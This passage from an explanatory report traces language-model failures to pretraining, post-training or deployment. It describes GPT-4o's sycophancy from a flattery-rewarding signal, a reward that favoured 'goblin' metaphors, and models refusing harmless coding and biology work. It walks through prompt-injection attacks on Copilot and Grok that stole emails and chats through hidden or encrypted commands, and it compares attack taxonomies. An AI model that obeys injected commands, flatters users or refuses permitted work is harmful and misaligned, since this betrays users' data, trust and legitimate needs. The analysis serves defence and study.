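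OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem partly because none of the tests that a model had to pass measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI gave the trial more weight. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the trial had the same bias as the new reward and was unlikely to expose it.

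The timing and the rollback are good evidence that the update caused the failure, and since each such update involves new post-training, they point to post-training as the origin. The evidence that the thumbs ratings in particular were responsible is weak, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published neither a measure of sycophancy before and after the update nor a training run without the new signal. The Sunday change to the system prompt reduced a failure that had probably come from training, so a fix that works at deployment does not show that the failure originated there.

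A year later, OpenAI published much better evidence about a less serious problem. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

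Nerdy's playful system prompt could have caused that difference without any fault in training. So OpenAI compared responses to the same problems during reinforcement learning, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt and by nearly the same proportion without it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

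The diagnosis here is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI identified a specific reward and measured what it favoured, although the behaviour isn't a failure to refuse or to follow instructions. The evidence lacks a comparison with a model trained without that reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the goblins.

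### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a person who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point them to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

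The wording is a little misleading, because a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. Only the input changes, so the question is why the same training has less effect on a longer input. Safety training may have included too few long conversations. Early messages may lose influence as later ones accumulate, as in the multi-turn tests Kutomanov describes. ChatGPT also drops parts of very long conversations, so the model may no longer have the message that revealed the risk. These explanations point to different origins, and OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length that might help distinguish them. The admission is still credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own safeguards.

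OpenAI described a separate problem in which the classifiers meant to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated a reply's severity and let it through. When that happens, both the model that wrote the reply and the product that showed it have failed, and the user can't tell how many safeguards there were.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports progress in handling long conversations and risks that span several conversations. OpenAI trained the model to interpret requests in light of earlier signs of distress and introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another. In its internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In its tests across separate conversations with GPT-5.5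 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

Without the starting rates, it's hard to know how good the results are. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries address a clear deployment problem, because a model can't respond to a warning in a conversation it never receives, however it is trained. The improvement within single conversations suggests that post-training also fell short, but OpenAI changed its policies, its training and the available context without reporting the separate effect of each change.

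### System instructions and filters

Anthropic was better able to isolate causes when it investigated complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system instruction, added on April 16, that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

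This is close to a proper experiment, since only one part of the input changed and the models stayed the same. It supports an unusual deployment cause, in which a valid instruction, the length limit, had the side effect of lowering the quality of the work. But the drop was small and appeared on one test, and the length limit can't explain complaints that began in early March.

Anthropic attributed the earlier complaints to two other changes. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code reasoned less by default. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude then kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The two changes overlapped for almost two weeks and affected different users, so the complaints looked like a general decline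 in the model. None of the three causes involved retraining the model.

Apparent over-refusal can also come from outside the model. SC Media reported that users of Opus 4.7 had harmless requests blocked, including ordinary software development and work in structural biology. The users blamed a classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy. If they're right, the classifier would still block these requests even if the model were trained to judge them better. But users who see only a blocked request have limited means of checking what blocked it.

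Another complaint concerned a badly worded reminder. In *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user of Anthropic's Managed Agents wrote that the service attached an instruction to check for malware to every file that Claude read. Claude would decide that the file was harmless but still take the instruction to forbid any changes to the code, and quit. Another user got Claude to stop scanning the files by telling it that the code wasn't malware.

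If these accounts are accurate, the reminder triggered the refusals, but how the model interpreted it also mattered. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* warns that this model is likely to take instructions more literally than other models do. A reminder that one model interprets as intended could therefore lead a later model to refuse, in which case both deployment and post-training would have contributed to the failure. Running the same tasks with and without the reminder on two models would show how much each contributed, but the discussion doesn't include such a comparison.

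### Assistants that read outside content

In October 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. According to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet, it followed hidden instructions in the file instead. It retrieved recent emails and put their contents into a diagram that could send them to an attacker when the user clicked on it. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) reports that the data got out through the product's handling of diagrams.

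In Logue's demonstration, the model treated the spreadsheet's text as a command, and the product let the resulting diagram carry private data to an outside address. This is good evidence for both failures, and the second clearly originated in deployment. The demonstration doesn't establish why the model obeyed the text.

Several similar reports appeared in August 2026, and some named the wrong product. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes a newly disclosed flaw to Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, identifies the product in *CoSnitch* (2026) as Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The United Nations University also states that the flaw didn't affect the enterprise product. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026. Varonis knew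 of no attacks that had used it.

Varonis found three weaknesses in Copilot. One depended on the model misjudging the source of a command, and the other two were failures of product design and permissions. A specially made link could submit an attacker's text as soon as the user opened it. The model received that text as the user's own message, so even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have had reason to obey it. Copilot could also search the user's connected accounts and contact outside addresses without asking for approval.

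The third weakness was prompt injection in the usual sense. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, commands in the page could make it save an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations. Here the model did follow text that it should have treated as data. But the mistake had lasting effects because the product let a web page trigger a permanent change without the user's consent.

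An earlier flaw called SearchLeak, also found by Varonis, did affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web reported that it could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), it combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web security flaws. Since the attack needed all three, fixing one of the web flaws might have stopped it without any change to the model.

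The Grok case is harder to diagnose. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a demonstration by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI. While summarising a web page that contained disguised commands, xAI's assistant Grok followed them and sent the user's chats and personal information to an outside address. Adversa had told xAI about the attack in June, but it still worked when the press reported it on August 20. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Utevsky also demonstrated the technique on Google's Gemini, where it got around safety rules. That is closer to a jailbreak than to data theft.

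SC Media's explanation is that safety filters check the text before the model decodes it and so can't recognise the commands, which is a deployment failure. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) suggests instead that the model may treat text it has decoded itself as trusted internal information. This resembles role confusion, though a demonstration from outside the model can't confirm it. Under either explanation, the theft also required permission to send private data out.

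Successful attacks on a few products show that these models failed under these conditions. They don't establish Ars Technica's much broader conclusion that language models are incapable of solving the root causes of prompt injection. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, other models ignored nearly every injected command. The cases do support Ars Technica's narrower complaint that companies often fix the leak without changing the model's behaviour.

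Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how OpenAI blocked one way of stealing data by restricting how ChatGPT's agent could use web addresses. The security company Radware then found another way that the new rules allowed, and OpenAI tightened them again. Both restrictions could prevent thefts, but neither taught the model to ignore an attacker's commands.

### Few recorded incidents

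Prompt injection is easy to demonstrate, but it accounts for relatively few recorded incidents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, compared incidents with practitioners' opinions for its 2026 list of risks. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

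Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough information to classify. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database.

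This hypothesis is reasonable, but the low count doesn't prove it. A laboratory success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, while an incident count also depends on how many attacks people attempt and how many successful ones become public. Suppose an assistant handles a billion conversations, attackers target one in 100,000, and 5% of those attacks succeed. If one in a hundred of the 500 successes ends up in a database, the database records five. If attackers instead targeted one conversation in a thousand and succeeded 0.05% of the time, the database would still record five, even though the model's failure rate per attack would be 100 times lower.

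Attacks are very likely under-reported. A successful injection can end with a normal-looking summary, so the victim may have no reason to complain. Varonis found that saving an attacker's instructions in Copilot's memory left no record that ordinary security tools would flag, so its lack of evidence of attacks is only limited evidence that none happened. A company that discovers an attack may fix the flaw quietly. When an attack combines several flaws, as SearchLeak did, a database may list it under data exposure or a web vulnerability.

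Layered defences probably also reduce the number of recorded incidents. Filters can remove some commands, and permission checks can stop an agent that has already obeyed one. In the second case the model has failed but nothing is stolen, so a low number of incidents would be weak evidence that the model follows the instruction hierarchy well. Coker reports that OWASP advises developers to assume the model's defences will eventually fail and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

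Low attacker interest would produce the same pattern even if the defences had no effect. A criminal who can steal a password with an ordinary fake email has little reason to develop an attack on an AI assistant. Counts of attempted and blocked injections, and of conversations exposed to outside content, would help distinguish low interest from effective defences. Providers are in the best position to collect those figures, but the OWASP comparison relies on public databases.

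The databases also differ in what they count. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), from an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classes the Grok flaw as "directly linked to harm", although the entry describes a discovery by security researchers. A database that counted only thefts from real victims would leave out this demonstration.

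## How failures are classified and traced to a cause

Incident databases count different things partly because people classify these failures differently. A security team, a standards body and a researcher each need different information about the same event. Most schemes sort failures by features visible from outside the model, such as how a command arrived or what the attacker wanted, so two failures with different origins can get the same label.

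### Attacker goals and application risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks to give the field a common vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, the attacker's goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or misuse it for something its safeguards forbid. The taxonomy also separates direct prompting by a user from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls content that the model reads.

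The life-cycle stage records when the attacker acts, which may not be when the failure originated. For example, a command on a web page is classified as an attack on a deployed model, even if the model obeys it only because post-training included too few such commands.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems for security teams. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, each representing an attacker's goal. Four mainly concern preparation: reconnaissance, resource development, AI model access and attack staging. Nine concern getting into a system and operating there: initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, and command and control. The remaining three are collection, exfiltration (stealing data) and impact. ATLAS also marks techniques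 as feasible, demonstrated or realized, a distinction that is sometimes unclear in incident databases. Security teams can use the catalogue to rehearse attacks, and MITRE (2026) describes initial scenarios that include prompt injection against company chatbots.

ATLAS treats prompt injection as one technique with direct and indirect forms. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* entry, which reproduces the ATLAS definition, covers prompts that arrive through a separate data channel, such as a website. In D3FEND's *Direct* entry, the attacker is a user who may only want harmful content. ATLAS therefore counts many jailbreaks as prompt injections, even when the model has correctly identified the speaker.

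OWASP's list ranks risks to applications so that developers know what to fix first. The latest version, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), came out in August. SC Media gives the ten categories in order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
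8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Some of these categories do point to deployment as the cause. According to Coker, excessive agency comes mainly from giving a model too many functions, permissions or opportunities to act alone. Invicti notes that the improper output handling category now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's reply. OWASP also has a separate list for models that act as agents, first published in December 2025.

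The prompt injection category doesn't specify where a failure originates. Coker describes it as covering any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, whether or not its author was malicious. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel attributes the lack of reliable privilege boundaries to the architecture. That may explain many injections, but the category also includes injections that better training would have prevented.

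OWASP also publishes a crosswalk that, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Resources Library*, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to established frameworks. The crosswalk helps a company find the right control, but it can't supply information about causes if the original categories lack it.

### Attack techniques

Organisers of prompt-hacking competitions usually sort attacks by technique. HackAPrompt, a competition described in a 2023 paper, collected about 600,000 prompts. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues combined HackAPrompt's categories with others and used them to label 1,364 conversations from their own challenge. In that challenge, 48 students attacked Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English.

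The taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Some of these names have different meanings in other schemes. "Data poisoning" here means misleading material earlier in the conversation, whereas OWASP's category covers corruption of the data or model itself. "Privilege escalation" here means that a user pretends to have special rights, while in ATLAS an attacker actually gains them. Someone who matched categories by name could therefore attribute a failure to training data when its cause was entirely within one conversation.

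Data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%, and encoding had the lowest, at 9.4%. Requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. These rates don't measure how well each technique works on its own, because most attacks combined techniques. As a result, the family counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations. The students also chose which technique to use for each task, and some tasks were much easier than others.

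Giarrusso and colleagues link conflicting goals to competing objectives and encoding to mismatched generalisation, the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. They also suggest that persuasion works because models learn patterns of social influence from human dialogue, which would point to pretraining. Their challenge didn't test these explanations, since it used one model and didn't change its training.

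Other schemes use several labels instead of one. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives a prompt injection one code for how the text reached the model and another for how the attacker worded it. *JailBound* (2026) combines the category of risk, the application domain and the type of attack. These labels make similar cases easier to find, but none of them identifies a cause.

### Requests that call for something other than compliance

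Brahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, classify the request instead of the attack. Their dataset, CoCoNot, tests whether models know when not to comply, and has five categories:

- incomplete requests, such as questions with a false premise;
- unsupported requests, which need an ability the model doesn't have;
- indeterminate requests, such as questions that nobody can answer;
- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with feelings or experiences;
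- requests with safety concerns.

This scheme is useful because some requests call for something other than an answer or a refusal, such as correcting a false premise or asking about a missing detail. The dataset also includes similar requests that a model should answer, to detect over-refusal.

CoCoNot's categories describe the correct behaviour, not why a model fails to produce it. For example, a model might invent an answer to an impossible question because pretraining text rarely contains admissions of ignorance, or because raters rewarded confident replies. CoCoNot would put both failures in the same category.

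### Weaknesses in training

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, from April 2025, tries to classify attacks by why they succeed. It keeps competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as categories and adds two more, lack of robustness and mixed attacks. Lack of robustness means that safety training included too few examples of some harmful requests, so small changes to a prompt can get past refusal, whereas mismatched generalisation means that the training missed a kind of text altogether.

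Having no training examples differs only in degree from having too few, and outsiders usually can't see the training data to check which is true. The taxonomy classifies attacks based on published descriptions of how they work, so its categories are still hypotheses about the model. Its conclusion that the gaps in alignment are "structural, not accidental" would need evidence from training experiments. Qi and colleagues' recovery training suggests that at least some gaps are easy to fill.

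Ten of the text attacks in the taxonomy fit more than one weakness, and two of them fit all three. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) still uses Wei and colleagues' two causes, but notes that effective attacks often combine strategies. Closely related attacks can also be assigned to different causes. Giarrusso and colleagues classify a request to begin the response with a particular phrase under competing objectives, while *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* treats forcing an affirmative opening as a mismatch in the output.

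### Whether annotators agree

A scheme is more useful if different people give the same event the same label. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If annotators agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

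The available agreement figures mostly come from related tasks. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged 100 responses to malicious questions, but not why the model gave them, and reached a kappa of 0.86. *CTI2TTP* (2026) tested labels from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Annotators decided whether sentences in threat reports described particular techniques, and reached 0.76 on one dataset and 0.74 on the disputed cases in another. They disagreed about techniques that a report implied without naming. The same problem could arise with ATLAS, which has a similar structure, when an incident report leaves out how the attack worked.

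Technique labels may be harder to apply consistently. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques used in successful attacks. It found 22% of the human family-level labels, and 26% when the prompt included the taxonomy. The test compared one model with human labels, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree.

People can agree perfectly on how to label a failure without knowing what caused it. For example, two people can agree that a command was on a web page without knowing why the model obeyed it.

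### One event under six schemes

In an earlier example, a company's assistant emailed an employee's project notes to an outside address because of a hidden line on a web page. The table classifies this event under each of the main schemes.

| Scheme | Label | What the label reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, with loss of privacy | The channel and the attacker's goal | Why the model obeyed |
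| ATLAS, MITRE | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration | The steps of the attack | Whether the model misread the source or ignored it |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | The harm and the permissions that allowed it | Which change in training would have helped |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Embedded prompting, a form of obfuscation | How the attacker hid the command | The permission to send email |
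| CoCoNot, Brahman and colleagues | None for the employee's request | The employee asked for something harmless | The attacker's command |
| *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* | Possibly mismatched generalisation or competing objectives | A hypothesis about training | Evidence for choosing between them |

OWASP's labels are the most useful for preventing the next theft, because "excessive agency" refers to something the company can change immediately. The technique label could mislead an investigator. Giarrusso and colleagues associate obfuscation with mismatched generalisation, but a command hidden from the employee may be in ordinary language. The model might have seen thousands of similar sentences during training and still have learned the wrong response.

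### Tests on the input

Tracing a failure to its origin requires changing one possible cause at a time and checking whether the failure goes away. The following sequence combines methods from published experiments and is not an established standard. It starts with tests that don't require access to the model's weights.

The company should first save the exact string that the model received, including the role tags and tool output, and run it many times. If the model sends the email in 12% of runs, ten runs have a 28% chance of missing the failure. The string may also reveal a deployment fault, such as software that pasted the web page into the user message or dropped the company's rule. If correcting that fault stops the failure, that is strong evidence that deployment caused it.

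The company can also rerun the task with one permission removed. Poireault describes the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Blocking emails to strangers would prevent this theft, so deployment is one of its causes, but this wouldn't explain why the model obeyed. The block may not stop other attacks, since Fogel warns that some need only two of the three properties.

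A program can detect some failures, such as an unsent email, but others need a judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main automated grader gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.7% of pairs when it received an identical prompt again. On one sample, two graders agreed on 92.5% of responses, but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.434 because nearly all the responses were refusals. A difference of a few points between two versions of a prompt may therefore come from the grading.

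The next step is to reword the command without changing its meaning. If the model obeys a version that sounds like the employee but ignores one that sounds like an advertisement, the architecture doesn't force it to obey the command, and the likely problem is what it learned about style in pretraining or post-training. If every version works equally well, style is a less likely explanation.

A failure can depend on a combination of features. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses a factorial design, which tests combinations of features, to study whether manipulative phrasing makes models less truthful. The company could test two versions each of the command's style, language and position, which gives eight prompts. Running each prompt 100 times would show, for example, whether style matters only when the command comes last.

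The company should then put the same command in the system text, the user message and the tool output, at a similar distance from the end of the input, since position can affect how much authority the model gives a command. If the model obeys equally often in all three places, the company should check whether the software merged the roles, which would be a deployment fault. If the role tags are intact, the model either hasn't learned what they mean or can't use them well enough. If it obeys tool output less often than user text, but still too often, this suggests that post-training taught it only part of the instruction hierarchy.

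Outsiders can do most of this if the provider lets them set the text for each role. Users of a finished app usually can't see or change the system text, and they may not know whether a filter has altered the result.

### Tests on the model and its training

Comparing the base model with the aligned model helps show whether a failure comes from pretraining or post-training. If the base model already tends to carry out commands inside documents, the tendency probably comes from pretraining, and post-training failed to remove it. If the tendency appears only in the aligned model, it more likely comes from post-training. The comparison needs a format that the base model can handle, because a model that was never trained on tool messages may fail for that reason alone. When a model has public versions from every training stage, as Olmo 3 does, researchers can further narrow down where the change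 occurred.

Researchers can then look inside the model for information about the command's source. If a probe with good controls finds the correct source just before the model acts, and the model obeys the command anyway, post-training has probably failed to teach it what to do with that information. If the source information is weak, and strengthening it stops the failure, the problem is more likely to be how the model represents roles. This step can't show whether that problem comes from the architecture or from training.

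Researchers should combine probing with interventions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal methods, describes CASPER, a method that removes parts of layers and measures the effect on safety. Its results suggest that early layers help the model recognise harmful prompts, which is compatible with the evidence that later layers determine whether the model refuses.

The most direct test is to retrain the model with one factor changed:

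- To test the architecture, give every token a separate source signal and keep the training data the same.
- To test pretraining, change the pretraining text and repeat the same post-training.
- To test post-training, add examples of commands in tool output and keep everything else the same.

A large fall in failures would support the factor that changed. Each version needs several training runs to allow for chance differences.

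The effects of these changes aren't additive. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, source labels raised resistance to injections by almost 16 points with ordinary training data, but could have added at most 0.8 points on the same test once the training data included examples of injections. The share of these failures attributable to the architecture therefore depends on the training data.

Outsiders without the weights can't read hidden states, change the architecture or repeat pretraining. They can compare base and aligned models only if the provider offers access to both. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, which is how Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5. If fine-tuning on extra examples removes a failure, the outsider knows that post-training could have prevented it, but not whether different pretraining text or a different architecture would have too.
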